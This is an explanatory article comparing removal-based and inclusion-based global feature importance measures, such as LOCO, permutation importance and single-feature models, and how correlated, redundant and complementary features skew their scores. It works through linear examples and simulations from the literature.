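# Removal-Based and Inclusion-Based Global Feature Importance: How Each Treats Correlated and Complementary Features

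## What do the two families of importance measures compute?

Interpretable machine learning is the study of how predictive models arrive at their outputs. One of its tools is the feature importance score, a number assigned to each input of a model. For example, a hospital may train a model to predict which patients will return within a month from their age, blood pressure and forty laboratory results, and its doctors may want to know how much each input contributes to the accuracy of the predictions. The scores depend heavily on the method, and two respectable methods applied to the same data can rank the same input at the top and at the bottom.

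Many of these scores are based on two procedures. Removal takes one feature away from the full set and measures how much worse the predictions become. Inclusion supplies that feature alone and measures how much better the predictions are than a guess made with no features. The two results match when the features are independent and their effects simply add together, which is rare in practice.

### Loss and predictive power

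In supervised prediction, an analyst has cases with known values of the features X₁, …, X_d and a target Y, and trains a model f to predict Y from the features. A loss function ℓ measures the error of each prediction against the true value. The usual loss is squared error for a numerical target and cross-entropy for a categorical one. Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the class that occurred. The expected loss, or risk, is the average of ℓ over the population of cases, and analysts estimate it on data held back from training.

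A global importance score averages over the population, while a local one concerns a single prediction, such as why the model flagged one patient. A feature can matter a great deal for a few patients but add little to overall accuracy. Removal and inclusion scores are both global and loss-based. *xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026) implements this class of methods in an R package.

To compare features on this footing one needs a measure of what any set of them is worth. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, define the predictive power of a set S as a difference between two losses:

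v(S) = (lowest expected loss of any constant prediction) − (lowest expected loss of any model that uses only the features in S)

The first term is the loss of the best prediction made without features; under squared error, that prediction is the mean of Y. So v is zero for the empty set ∅. Adding a feature to S never lowers v, because the best model can ignore the added feature. Under squared error, v(S) equals Var(E[Y | X_S]), the variance of the mean of Y given the features in S, which is the amount of variance in Y that those features explain. Under cross-entropy, v(S) is the mutual information between Y and the features in S, which measures how much knowing those features reduces uncertainty about the class.

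For example, let Y = 2X₁ + X₂ + noise, where X₁, X₂ and the noise are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The variance of Y is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, so the best constant prediction has an expected squared error of 6. The best model with X₁ alone predicts 2X₁ and has an error of 2. The best model with X₂ alone has an error of 5, and the best model with both features has an error of 1, the variance of the noise. Subtracting each model's error from 6 gives v({1}) = 4, v({2}) = 1 and v({1,2}) = 5.

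Nobody has the best possible model in practice. What an analyst usually has is one fitted model that expects all the features at once, and Covert and colleagues give a second version of predictive power for that situation. They let the model f cope with missing features by averaging its predictions over the values that those features tend to take, given the ones that remain:

f_S(x_S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

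v_f(S) = E[ℓ(f_∅, Y)] − E[ℓ(f_S(X_S), Y)]

Here f_∅ is the model's average prediction. The calculation involves no retraining, and it measures how much predictive power this particular model gets from the features in S.

The two versions can differ. Suppose that training on the example above produced the model f = 2X₁, which omits X₂. Then v_f({2}) = 0 while v({2}) = 1, and v_f({1,2}) = 4 while v({1,2}) = 5. Both sets of values are correct, because X₂ is informative about the target but this model doesn't use it. Burk and colleagues distinguish three things an importance analysis can describe: a fitted model, the learning algorithm that produced it (whose models vary from one training sample to the next), and the process that generates the data. The quantity v_f describes the fitted model, and v describes the data-generating process.

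Covert and colleagues prove that v_f(S) = v(S) for every S in two standard cases where f is optimal. In the first, the loss is squared error and f is the conditional mean E[Y | X]. In the second, the loss is cross-entropy and f outputs the true class probabilities. For squared error, averaging E[Y | X] over the missing features gives E[Y | X_S] by the law of iterated expectations, and this is the best prediction from S. The same averaging works for probabilities. The equality extends to all strictly proper scoring rules, the losses for probability forecasts whose expected value is lowest only when the forecast gives the true probabilities. It can fail under absolute error, even when f is optimal, because the best prediction is then the conditional median, and an average of medians need not be the median of the pooled cases.

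### The removal score and the inclusion score

Imagine building up the feature set one feature at a time. Predictive power climbs from zero to v(all features), and each feature contributes the step that occurs when it joins. The size of that step may depend on which features are already present. The two scores are the steps for the same feature at opposite ends of the climb:

Removal score of X_j = v(all features) − v(all features except j)

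Inclusion score of X_j = v({j}) − v(∅) = v({j})

The removal score is the change in value when X_j is added last, and the inclusion score is the change when it is added first. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, call these conditional importance and marginal importance, respectively. Neither score can be negative when defined with v. They can be negative when defined with v_f, because a poor model may predict better without a feature it uses badly.

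In the example, X₁ contributes 4 when it is added first and 5 − 1 = 4 when it is added last. X₂ contributes 1 when it is added first and 5 − 4 = 1 when it is added last. The contributions match because the effects add up and the features are independent. Since the effects add up, each feature has its own term in the best prediction. Since the features are independent, knowing X₁ does not change the expected value of the X₂ term, and the variances of the two terms sum. Each feature therefore adds the same amount of predictive power whichever others are present. This also holds for nonlinear effects. If Y = g₁(X₁) + … + g_d(X_d) + noise, with independent features and any curves g_j, then v(S) is the sum of Var(g_j(X_j)) over the features in S, and the two scores are equal for every feature.

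Without either condition, the scores generally differ. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen note that under squared error they coincide only in very special cases, such as additive models with independent features.

### Which methods belong to which family

Many procedures in common use estimate one of these two quantities, often without defining it. Covert and colleagues set the two families side by side in a single framework. They call a method an additive importance measure if its scores φ₁, …, φ_d, together with some constant φ₀, provide a stand-in for predictive power of the form

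u(S) = φ₀ + the sum of φ_j over the features j in S, with u(S) ≈ v(S).

Since v is rarely additive, a sum of this kind cannot match it for every subset, and the two families match it on different subsets. Inclusion scores, with φ₀ = 0, reproduce v exactly for the empty set and for each feature alone. Removal scores, with φ₀ equal to v(all features) minus the sum of the scores, reproduce it exactly for the full set and for each set that lacks one feature. Both can be very inaccurate for other subsets. For example, two identical copies of a feature with a predictive power of 3 have inclusion scores of 3 and 3, which implies a power of 6 for the pair, although its power is only 3. Their removal scores are both 0, so φ₀ must be 3, which implies a power of 3 for the empty set, although it has none. The framework has a third category for methods that account for all subsets, such as Shapley importance.

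The most literal removal method is ablation with refitting, which means training one model on all the features and another without X_j, then subtracting the first model's loss from the second's. Statisticians call this leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen point out that, under squared error, LOCO converges to the population removal score if both fitted models converge to the best possible predictors for their feature sets. If they don't, the estimate reflects the models' shortcomings as well as the feature's importance. For instance, if a linear model fails to capture a curved relationship, LOCO will give inaccurate scores to the features involved in it.

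LOCO requires fitting a new model for every feature. Permutation importance instead keeps one fitted model and shuffles the values of X_j across rows, which breaks the link between the feature and the target. The score is the resulting rise in loss. Conditional permutation importance replaces the shuffle with a draw that preserves the dependence of X_j on the other features, and a cruder variant substitutes the mean of X_j in every row. Covert and colleagues put all three in the removal family as approximations to the last step of v_f, some closer than others.

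The oldest inclusion-based measure is the squared correlation between X_j and Y, which equals the share of the variance of Y that a straight-line fit on X_j alone explains. A more flexible model trained on X_j alone also picks up curved relationships, and the importance of X_j is then the loss of a constant prediction minus the loss of this model. This calculation is also called leave-one-covariate-in (LOCI), by analogy with LOCO. Burk and colleagues include LOCI in their package but consider it rarely useful in practice, because it measures the association between one feature and the target, and they say better tools exist for that. They think more highly of the version that leaves in a group of features. Measures of one-to-one association are still common in fields such as computational biology, where researchers must often screen a very large number of candidate genes.

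The term "removal-based" has a wide and a narrow sense. A companion paper, *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020), uses it for any explanation that quantifies the impact of removing groups of features from a model. This class contains 26 methods, each described by three choices: how it removes features, which model behaviour it examines, and how it summarises the results over subsets. It includes SHAP and SAGE, which are both built on Shapley values. It also includes single-feature models, which the paper treats as models with all the other features removed, so the inclusion score is removal-based in this wide sense. In the narrow sense, the removal family contains only methods that take one feature out of the full set and leave the rest in place.

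Grömping (2007), in *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition*, traces both scores to a survey that the psychologist Richard Darlington published in 1968. The survey included the squared correlation of each regressor with the response, and the regressor's "usefulness", which is the increase in R² (the proportion of variance that a regression explains) when the regressor is added to a model that already contains all the others. Grömping adds that the two scores are equal for uncorrelated regressors but can differ greatly for correlated ones. Groemping (2023), in *Relative Importance of Regressors in Linear Models*, the manual for an R package by the same statistician, calls them "first" and "last".

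### Redundant and complementary features

Features are redundant when they carry the same information about the target. An online statistics lesson, *Measuring the Importance of Variables in Multiple Regression (2 of 3)* and *Measuring the Importance of Variables in Multiple Regression (3 of 3)*, gives figures for a regression that predicts college grades from school grades, SAT scores and letters of recommendation. R² is 0.3997 with all three features and 0.3985 without the letters, so the letters' removal score is 0.0012. Yet the letters alone have a correlation of 0.35 with college grades, so their inclusion score is about 0.12, roughly a hundred times as large. This is probably because teachers write warmly about pupils with good grades, and the model already includes school grades.

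Complementary features provide more information about the target together than the sum of what each provides alone. For example, suppose a staircase lamp has a switch at each end, and flipping either switch changes the state of the lamp. Someone who knows only one switch's position has to guess whether the lamp is on, but someone who knows both positions and the wiring can be certain. The inclusion score of each switch is therefore zero, while its removal score equals the entire predictive power of the pair.

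Redundancy differs from correlation because it depends on the target as well as on the two features. Grömping's formulas for two regressors show this. Let both regressors have variance 1 and coefficient 1. If their correlation is 0.5, each explains 2.25 units of variance alone and the two together explain 3, less than the sum of 4.5, so they are partly redundant. If their correlation is −0.5, each explains 0.25 alone and the two together explain 1, twice the sum of 0.5. The second pair is just as strongly correlated as the first but is complementary, because a high value of one regressor tends to accompany a low value of the other, which masks part of the effect of each until both are in the model.

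Two features can also be redundant without being correlated. For example, a normally distributed feature with mean 0 is uncorrelated with its own square. If the target is that square plus noise, a model can predict it equally well from either feature, and using both does not improve the prediction.

Covert and colleagues describe one failure for each family. In an ablation study, two perfectly correlated features with substantial predictive power would both appear unimportant, and single-feature models would underestimate the importance of two complementary features. The removal score of a duplicate is correctly zero, as is the inclusion score of one staircase switch, but both scores fall short of the joint predictive power of the feature's group. In this sense, a family of measures understates a group G when the scores of the features in G sum to less than v(G).

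For the two copies with a predictive power of 3, each removal score is 0, so the scores sum to 0. Suppose the copies are two blood tests that always return the same reading. A hospital that wants to save the cost of one test can rely on the score of 0, since dropping either test doesn't reduce accuracy. But if it drops both tests because both scores are 0, it loses all 3 units of predictive power.

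## Why does removing a feature understate features that overlap with others?

When an analyst removes a feature and refits the model, the smaller model can use the remaining features differently. If those features carry some of the removed feature's information, the model recovers that part from them, and the loss rises only because of the part it cannot recover. Because of this substitution, a removal score leaves out whatever information a feature shares with the others.

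In the example of the two identical blood tests, the target could be their reading plus noise. The full model may then put a weight of 0.5 on each test, or 0.9 on one and 0.1 on the other, because any two weights that add up to 1 give the same predictions. When the analyst deletes test A and refits, test B gets the whole weight of 1. The predictions and the loss don't change, so test A scores 0. Test B scores 0 by the same argument. Each score is calculated with the other test still available, so neither measures the effect of deleting both.

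### Two correlated features

Exact copies are an extreme case. For partial overlap, let Y = b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + noise, where both features have mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is r, and the noise is independent of them. Assume also that the features are jointly normal, so that the expected value of X₁ given X₂ is rX₂. Then X₁ splits into two parts:

X₁ = rX₂ + (X₁ − rX₂)

A model that has only X₂ can compute the part rX₂. It cannot predict the remainder, which averages zero at every value of X₂ and has variance 1 − r². Putting the split into the equation for Y gives

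Y = (b₂ + b₁r)X₂ + b₁(X₁ − rX₂) + noise

So the best model without X₁ predicts (b₂ + b₁r)X₂. Refitting has changed the coefficient of X₂ from b₂ to b₂ + b₁r, and the extra b₁r is the substitution. The new model misses the term b₁(X₁ − rX₂), whose variance is b₁²(1 − r²). It also misses the noise, but so does the full model. Under squared error, the difference between the two losses is therefore

Removal score of X₁ = b₁²(1 − r²)

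The predictive power of the pair is the variance of b₁X₁ + b₂X₂, which is b₁² + b₂² + 2b₁b₂r. When both coefficients are 1, this equals 2(1 + r).

| Correlation r | Removal score of each feature | Sum of the two scores | Joint power of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 3.8 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 3.98 |

As the correlation rises, the pair becomes more valuable while each member becomes easier to replace. The sum of the scores is always a fraction 1 − r of the joint power, so it accounts for half of that power at r = 0.5 and for only a hundredth at r = 0.99. The individual scores fall slowly at first because r enters the formula as a square: at a correlation of 0.5, X₂ explains only a quarter of the variance of X₁. (A negative r gives the same individual scores but a smaller joint power, since the two features are then complementary.)

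The coefficient b₂ does not appear in the formula because X₂ can replace X₁ equally well whether or not X₂ has any effect of its own. If b₂ = 0, X₂ is a proxy, a feature that has no effect on the target but is correlated with one that does. With b₁ = 1 and r = 0.99, the proxy has a removal score of 0 and X₁ has a score of 0.02. An analyst who looked only at these scores would think that the data held almost no information about the target, although X₁ alone has a predictive power of 1.

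### Correlation distortion

Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, give the formula for a linear model with any number of features:

Removal score of X_j = β_j² × E[(X_j − E[X_j | all other features])²]

β_j is the coefficient of X_j in the full model. The other factor is the variance in X_j left unexplained by the best prediction from all the other features. For two features with unit variance, this is 1 − r². With more features, it can be close to zero even if no single feature predicts X_j well, because several may do so together.

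Verdinelli and Wasserman call β_j² the feature's intrinsic importance and the effect of the other factor "correlation distortion", which they termed "correlation bias" in an earlier paper, *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021). They worry that someone who sees a score near zero will conclude that the target does not depend on the feature, even though β_j may be large. The same misreading is possible in medicine, where researchers want to know which patient characteristics predict how much a treatment will help. In *Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity*, Morzywołek, Gilbert and Luedtke (2026) point out that two perfectly correlated characteristics will both have a leave-one-out importance of zero, however well they predict the benefit.

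Whether "distortion" is the right word depends on what importance means. Verdinelli and Wasserman hold that the coefficient in a linear model is a clear measure of a feature's importance, though they admit that this is debatable. They also accept that a score of zero for a duplicate feature is "technically correct". The score measures a feature's value given all the others, and the distortion arises when a reader takes it as a measure of the feature's own effect.

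The formula uses a conditional mean rather than a correlation coefficient, which can make a large difference. In one of their simulated designs, W is a standard normal feature and Z = 3W² + δ, where δ is noise with variance 1. The correlation between W and Z is zero. Yet if the target were Z plus noise, the removal score of Z would be only 1, although Z has a variance of 19, because W predicts everything in Z except δ. In their simulation, the target is instead 5W plus noise, and the removal score of W is the full 25, because Z gives information about the size of W but not its sign. A table of pairwise correlations would not show that W can replace most of Z but Z can't replace W.

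This example also shows that LOCO can miss substitution if the learning algorithm is too rigid. If the target is Z plus noise and the analyst fits linear regressions, the model without Z cannot represent the square of W. LOCO then gives Z a score of 19, while the population removal score is 1.

### Many mildly correlated features

When a feature overlaps with many others, removing it can understate its importance even if none of the correlations is high. Suppose the data contain k noisy measurements of one signal, such as k questionnaire items that measure the same trait, and the target is the signal itself. The signal is normally distributed with variance 1, and each measurement adds independent normal noise, also with variance 1. Any two measurements then have a correlation of 0.5.

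The best prediction uses the average of the measurements, in which the noise has variance 1/k. The remaining error is 1/(k + 1), so the joint power of the k measurements is 1 − 1/(k + 1) = k/(k + 1). Taking one measurement away leaves k − 1 of them, with a power of (k − 1)/k. The removal score of each measurement is the difference:

k/(k + 1) − (k − 1)/k = 1/(k(k + 1))

A single measurement scores 0.5. With two measurements, each scores 0.17. With ten, each scores 0.009, although the ten together have a power of 0.91. In general, the scores of k measurements add up to 1/k of their joint power.

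*Variable Importance in High-Dimensional Settings Requires Grouping* (Chamma, Thirion and Engemann, 2023) notes that correlations above 0.8 are known to be difficult, at least for linear models. No pair among the ten measurements is correlated that strongly, yet each measurement keeps less than 2% of the score it would have on its own. By comparison, when two features have a correlation of 0.5 and both coefficients are fixed at 1, each feature keeps 75% of the score it would have if the two were independent.

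By Verdinelli and Wasserman's formula, most of the lost importance comes from the smaller coefficient. The nine other measurements explain only 45% of the variance of the tenth, so the unexplained variance is still 1.1 out of 2. The coefficient shrinks much more, from 1/2 in a model with one measurement to 1/11 in a model with ten, and its square falls from 0.25 to 0.008. This is a problem for the view that the squared coefficient is a feature's intrinsic importance, because the coefficient depends on how many similar features the data include.

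### Duplicated columns and simulated correlations

The effect is easy to reproduce with real data. *Leave One Feature Out (LOFO) Importance*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's online book on interpretable machine learning, uses a random forest (a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees) to predict bicycle rentals from weather and calendar information. LOFO is another name for LOCO. In the original data, temperature and the previous number of rentals have the highest scores. Molnar then adds an exact copy of the temperature column and trains a new forest. Both temperature columns now score almost zero. He attributes the slight difference between their scores to randomness in training.

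Molnar says it would be wrong to conclude that the new forest does not rely on temperature. Deleting the copy brings back the original data, in which temperature was one of the two most important features. He adds that the result depends on whether the learner can compensate for a missing feature by relying more on the others, and he knows of no machine learning algorithm that can't. That seems right for an exact copy, but a linear regression cannot compensate when the substitute is a curved function of the missing feature.

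In *PFI, LOCO and Correlated Features*, Altmann simulated 1,000 rows in which the target was the sum of four normally distributed features plus a little noise. He set the correlation between two of the features, X₁ and X₂, to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 0.99 and kept the other two independent. He computed LOCO by dividing the error without the feature by the error with it, so a value of 1 means the feature makes no difference. At a correlation of 0.99, the values for X₁ and X₂ fell almost to 1 in a random forest, and the pattern was the same in a support vector machine and a linear model. All four features had the same coefficient, so only the correlation could explain why X₁ and X₂ scored lower than the other two.

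In another of Altmann's simulations, X₁ and X₃ entered the target through a sine function, while X₂ and X₄ entered directly. The sine weakens a feature's contribution, so X₂ should score higher than X₃. It did at low correlations, but the order reversed somewhere between 0.75 and 0.99. In theory, the order should reverse when the correlation r exceeds about 0.75. The removal score of X₂, 1 − r², then falls below the removal score of X₃, which is the variance of the sine of a standard normal variable, about 0.43. The size of the effect in fitted models therefore agrees well with the population formula.

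Altmann also duplicated a column in data on house prices in Boston. Originally, the number of rooms had a LOCO ratio of 1.8 and the share of lower-status residents had a ratio of 1.75. After he duplicated the lower-status column, both copies appeared unimportant. Adding noise to the copy lowered its correlation with the original to about 0.88 and restored some of the original's score. Real data sets often contain similarly correlated pairs, such as the same quantity measured on two days, though they rarely contain exact copies.

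### Why more data does not help

Collecting more data does not correct the low score that removal gives a correlated feature, although it does reduce the imprecision that correlation causes in ordinary regression. When two features are correlated, the data contain few cases in which one changes while the other stays the same, so the estimates of their separate coefficients are imprecise. In the two-feature example, the variance of the estimated coefficient is proportional to 1/(n(1 − r²)), where n is the number of rows. At r = 0.99 an analyst needs about fifty times as many rows as at r = 0 for the same precision, but with enough data the estimate still approaches the true coefficient, b₁.

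The removal score, however, is 0.02 in the whole population when b₁ = 1 and r = 0.99, so a larger sample only brings the estimate closer to 0.02. Verdinelli and Wasserman write that correlation "changes the estimand itself", meaning the population quantity that a method is meant to estimate. A large sample can make the misreading more persuasive, because it narrows the confidence interval around the low value.

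Estimation error can lower the score further. Verdinelli and Wasserman simulated a target that depended linearly on one feature of interest and 20 others, all equally correlated. They estimated a version of LOCO rescaled so that its true value was the same at every correlation. Standard random forests underestimated this value, and the error grew as the correlation rose. Fitting a linear regression first, and then a forest to its residuals, largely corrected this. Better estimation can therefore remove the forest's error, but ordinary LOCO would still converge to the low population value.

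### Removing correlated features as a group

The simplest remedy is to remove the overlapping features together, so that none of them can replace the others. Little, Zheng and Allen (2025), in *iLOCO*, note that removing a strongly correlated pair of important features causes a large loss, even though each has a score near zero. For a group G,

Removal score of G = v(all features) − v(all features except those in G)

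*A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* (2020) treats removal importance as a property of the population and notes that it applies to groups as easily as to single features. Au, Herbinger and colleagues (2021), in *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot*, call the refitting version leave-one-group-out. If the members of G are the only features, the score is their joint power, which is 3 for the two blood tests, 0.91 for the ten measurements, and 2(1 + r) for the correlated pair. If other features remain, the score is the part of that power that the remaining features cannot replace. Grouping also saves computation because the analyst refits the model once per group instead of once per feature.

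The drawback is that someone must choose the groups. Au and colleagues distinguish groups based on subject knowledge, such as all the readings from one medical device, from groups formed by an algorithm, for instance by clustering correlated features. If the choice is poor, one group can still substitute for another, as they show in a simulation with three groups of ten features each. The features in G₁ were noisy versions of a signal U, those in G₂ were near-copies of the features in G₁, and those in G₃ were noisy versions of an independent signal V. The target was 2U + V plus a little noise. When they removed each group in turn and refitted a support vector machine, the scores were −0.01 for G₁, 0.00 for G₂ and 1.01 for G₃. Yet G₁ or G₂ alone reduced the error by 3.93, while G₃ alone reduced it by only 0.58. Each group was sensible in itself, but G₁ and G₂ could replace each other and should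 have been removed together. That would have given a score close to 4, the variance of 2U.

Verdinelli and Wasserman suggest scoring a series of growing groups instead of committing to one. The analyst starts with the feature of interest, adds the remaining feature most correlated with it, computes the removal score of the pair, and continues until the group contains every feature. A plot of the score against group size shows how quickly the apparent importance grows. But the population score can never fall as the group grows, and a rise does not prove that the features overlap. For two independent features with coefficients of 1, the score rises from 1 to 2 when the second feature joins because that feature has its own effect.

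Molnar offers a procedure that doesn't require grouping features, for an analyst who only wants to discard useless inputs. The analyst deletes one low-scoring feature, refits the model, and recomputes all the scores before considering another deletion. Once the analyst deletes one of the two blood tests, the other's score rises from 0 to 3, so it stays in the model.

A group score also gives no information about the group's individual members. Chamma and colleagues count a group as important if at least one of its features influences the target. Their benchmark has 50 features in ten groups of five, with a correlation of 0.8 within each group, and only one feature in each of five groups affects the target. A perfect group method would therefore report five important groups containing 25 features, 20 of which have no effect. Individual removal scores can sometimes identify the five that do.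 If the groups are independent of one another, each active feature's score is about a quarter of its squared coefficient, while inactive features score 0. If the features in a group are exact copies, removal scores can't identify the active one, because nothing in the data distinguishes the copies.

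## Does it matter how the feature is removed?

When a model takes a long time to train, analysts often keep the original model and change its input data instead of refitting. They can change the data in several ways, and when features are correlated, two of these can give the same feature scores that differ by a factor of a hundred.

### Five ways to remove a feature

Altmann describes a model that predicts heart attacks from a patient's weight yesterday. Someone then adds the patient's weight today as another feature. An analyst might want to know how important today's weight is.

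Refitting keeps only the learning algorithm and the other columns fixed, so the score measures what those columns cannot supply.

Shuffling today's weight leaves the model, the other columns, and the overall distribution of its values unchanged. But it gives each patient someone else's weight, so a patient who weighed 60 kg yesterday may be recorded at 110 kg today. The score measures how much accuracy this model loses when the column contains no information about the patient.

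Conditional resampling also keeps the model, but it preserves the relationship between the features. A patient who weighed 60 kg yesterday receives a new value for today's weight that is close to 60 kg. The score therefore measures how much the model relies on the part of today's weight that yesterday's weight does not predict.

Averaging out (or marginalisation) is the technique behind v_f. It keeps the model and averages its predictions over the values of today's weight found among patients with the same weight yesterday, so the score is the last step of v_f. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) also describes a version that averages over values from the whole population, which ignores the relationship between the features, as shuffling does.

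Mean replacement sets every patient's weight today to the average and leaves the other features unchanged. The score measures how much the model relies on differences from that average.

### The linear case

Suppose the fitted model is linear, with coefficient b_j for feature X_j, and equals the conditional mean of Y. A technique that replaces X_j with some other value X̃_j changes the prediction by b_j(X̃_j − X_j). The noise in Y is unrelated to this change, so the expected squared error rises by

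b_j² × E[(X̃_j − X_j)²]

The four techniques that keep the model differ only in their choice of X̃_j.

Under shuffling, X̃_j is an independent draw from the distribution of X_j. The expected squared difference between two independent draws is twice the variance, so the score is 2b_j²Var(X_j), regardless of how X_j correlates with the other features. *Correlation and variable importance in random forests* (Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre, 2013) proves this and extends it to additive models with curved effects, where the score is twice the variance of the feature's own term.

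Under conditional resampling, X̃_j and X_j are independent draws from the distribution of X_j given the other features, so the score is 2b_j² times the variance in X_j that the other features don't explain. This is twice the removal score. Averaging out replaces X_j with its expected value given the other features, so the score is b_j² times the unexplained variance, which equals the removal score. Mean replacement gives b_j²Var(X_j).

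For two features with variance 1, coefficients of 1 and correlation r, the scores of each feature are as follows.

| Technique | Score | r = 0 | r = 0.9 | r = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refitting | 1 − r² | 1 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Averaging out, given the other feature | 1 − r² | 1 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Conditional resampling | 2(1 − r²) | 2 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| Mean replacement | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shuffling | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

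The factor of 2 arises because a randomly drawn value adds its own variation to the prediction. In *Conditional Feature Importance revisited*, Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2026) prove that averaging the predictions over m conditional draws gives 1 + 1/m times the removal score if the model and the sampler are accurate. A single draw therefore doubles the score, while fifty draws inflate it by 2%. The result also holds for nonlinear models. They present it as a correction to a 2021 paper that treated the conditional and refitting scores as equal. The factor doesn't affect rankings, because it is the same for every feature, but a single-draw conditional score must be halved to be comparable with a LOCO score.

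Shuffling only partly avoids the problem of redundancy. Each feature's score stays at 2 even when r = 0.99. Halving the scores to put them on the same scale as v gives 1 for each feature, or 2 in total, but the joint power of the pair is 3.98. The missing 1.98 comes from the covariance between the two features, which neither score includes. The shortfall is much larger under refitting, where the two scores add up to 0.04.

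### Models that split their weight

The shuffling score stays constant only if the coefficients do, and adding an overlapping feature usually changes them. For example, the two identical blood tests have a joint power of 3. If the data contain only one test, the model gives it a weight of 1 and shuffling gives it a score of 2 × 3 = 6. If the data contain both and the model gives each a weight of 0.5, each scores 2 × 0.25 × 3 = 1.5. Shuffling therefore also understates the tests' importance, though less than refitting, which gives both a score of 0.

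If a model splits a coefficient b equally over k exact copies of a feature with variance 1, each copy has a coefficient of b/k and a shuffling score of 2b²/k². With ten copies, each has a hundredth of the score that one would have alone, and their scores sum to a tenth of it. Random forests tend to spread their reliance over copies in this way, because some trees split on one copy and some on another.

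The split need not be equal. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the two blood tests score 4.86 and 0.06, although the model's predictions for real patients are unchanged. The shuffling score therefore depends on which of several equally accurate models training produced. Shuffling both columns together, with the same reordering of the patients, gives a score of 6 for any weights that add up to 1, so grouping solves this problem as well.

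Exact copies are not necessary for weight splitting. Gregorutti and colleagues consider p features with variance 1, in which every pair has correlation c and every feature has the same covariance τ with the target. They show that each feature has the score

2 × (τ / (1 − c + pc))²

When c approaches 1, the denominator approaches p, which gives the formula for exact copies. The number of features can matter more than the strength of the correlation. With two features correlated at 0.99, each scores about a quarter of what it would if they were independent, while with ten features correlated at 0.5, each scores only a thirtieth. The same happens to the ten noisy measurements of one signal, whose shuffling scores are 0.033 each, compared with 1 for a single measurement.

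Gregorutti and colleagues checked the formula against random forests trained on simulated data with 2 to 62 features, and the average scores followed the theoretical curve. They also give an example in which weight splitting reverses a ranking. Two features have a covariance of 0.7 with the target and a correlation of 0.9 with each other, while four independent features have a covariance of 0.6 with the target. The formula gives the correlated features a score of 0.27 each and the independent ones 0.72, so an analyst who discards the lowest-scoring features would discard the two most informative ones. But if only one of the two is deleted, the other's score rises to 0.98, the highest of all. They therefore recommend recomputing the scores after each deletion, as Molnar does for LOCO.

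### Combinations that never occur

Shuffling can also make the opposite error and give an irrelevant feature a high score. It breaks the feature's link to the other features as well as to the target, so some of the resulting rows could not exist. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that includes both sex and pregnancy status. Shuffling pregnancy status makes the model predict outcomes for pregnant men. The training data contains no such cases, so the predictions depend on how the learning algorithm extrapolates.

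In an example from Ewald and colleagues, Y and X₁ are independent standard normal variables, X₂ is an exact copy of X₁, and the model is f(x) = x₁ − x₂. On real data the model always predicts 0, which is the best possible prediction, and its expected squared error is 1. When X₁ is replaced by its shuffled version X̃₁, the prediction X̃₁ − X₂ has a variance of 2, so the expected error rises to 1 + 2 = 3. The permutation importance of X₁ is therefore 2, although X₁ does not help predict Y, either alone or together with X₂.

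The score could also be much larger. The model 10(x₁ − x₂) makes the same predictions on real data, but its permutation importance is 200. Mean replacement makes the same kind of error, giving the original model a score of 1. Conditional resampling gives the correct score of 0, because X₂ determines X₁, so the new value always equals the old one. Refitting also gives 0. Fitted models can contain such terms. In a simulation by Ewald and colleagues, a linear model learned the term 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂ for two nearly identical features that were independent of the target.

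More flexible models can go wrong without cancelling coefficients. In one experiment, Hooker and Mentch generated a target equal to x₁ plus a little noise, and an irrelevant feature x₂ with a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. They trained random forests on 200 rows. Near the data, the forests' predictions correctly varied with x₁ and hardly at all with x₂. But almost no rows combined a high x₁ with a low x₂ or the reverse, and in those corners of the feature space the predictions depended on both features. A tree with no data in a corner predicts the average of the training rows in the same leaf, which may come from the low or high end of the data depending on which feature the tree split on. Shuffling x₂ moves many rows into these corners, so the predictions change and x₂ appears important.

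In the same setting, the predictions of different neural networks were similar near the data but varied widely away from it, and this variation increased the error after shuffling.

Mean replacement can be misleading even with a single feature, if its effect is curved. Suppose that Y = X², where X is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the model predicts Y perfectly. Replacing X with its mean makes every prediction 0, which gives an expected squared error of 3. The best constant prediction is 1, the mean of X², and its error is only 2. Averaging out X avoids the extra error because it gives the model's average prediction, which is 1, rather than its prediction at the mean of X, which is 0.

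### Do correlated features score too high or too low?

Studies of random forests seem to disagree about how correlation affects shuffling scores. *Conditional variable importance for random forests* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2008) describes a bias in favour of correlated features. Gregorutti and colleagues find that scores fall as correlation rises. Hooker and Mentch find that scores rise with correlation in random forests and neural networks but not in linear models.

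Much of the disagreement comes from what each study holds constant. Gregorutti and colleagues fix the covariance between each feature and the target. If two features each have a covariance of 0.7 with the target, raising their correlation from 0 to 0.9 lowers each coefficient from 0.7 to 0.37, because each now accounts for part of the other's association with the target. The shuffling score falls from 0.98 to 0.27. A negative correlation raises the scores because it makes the features complementary.

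Hooker and Mentch fix the coefficients instead. The population score is then the same at every correlation, so any increase must come from differences between the fitted model and the true relationship. They simulated ten features, five of which had a coefficient of 1, and gave two of those five a correlation of 0.9. In forests and neural networks trained on 2,000 rows, the correlated pair ranked above the other three, and often above a feature with a coefficient of 1.2. In linear models, the features ranked in the correct order.

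Altmann's simulation, which also fixed the coefficients, gave a similar result. When the correlation was above 0.5, shuffling in random forests gave the two correlated features an average rank of about 1.5 and the two independent features about 3.5. LOCO ranked the two pairs in the opposite order.

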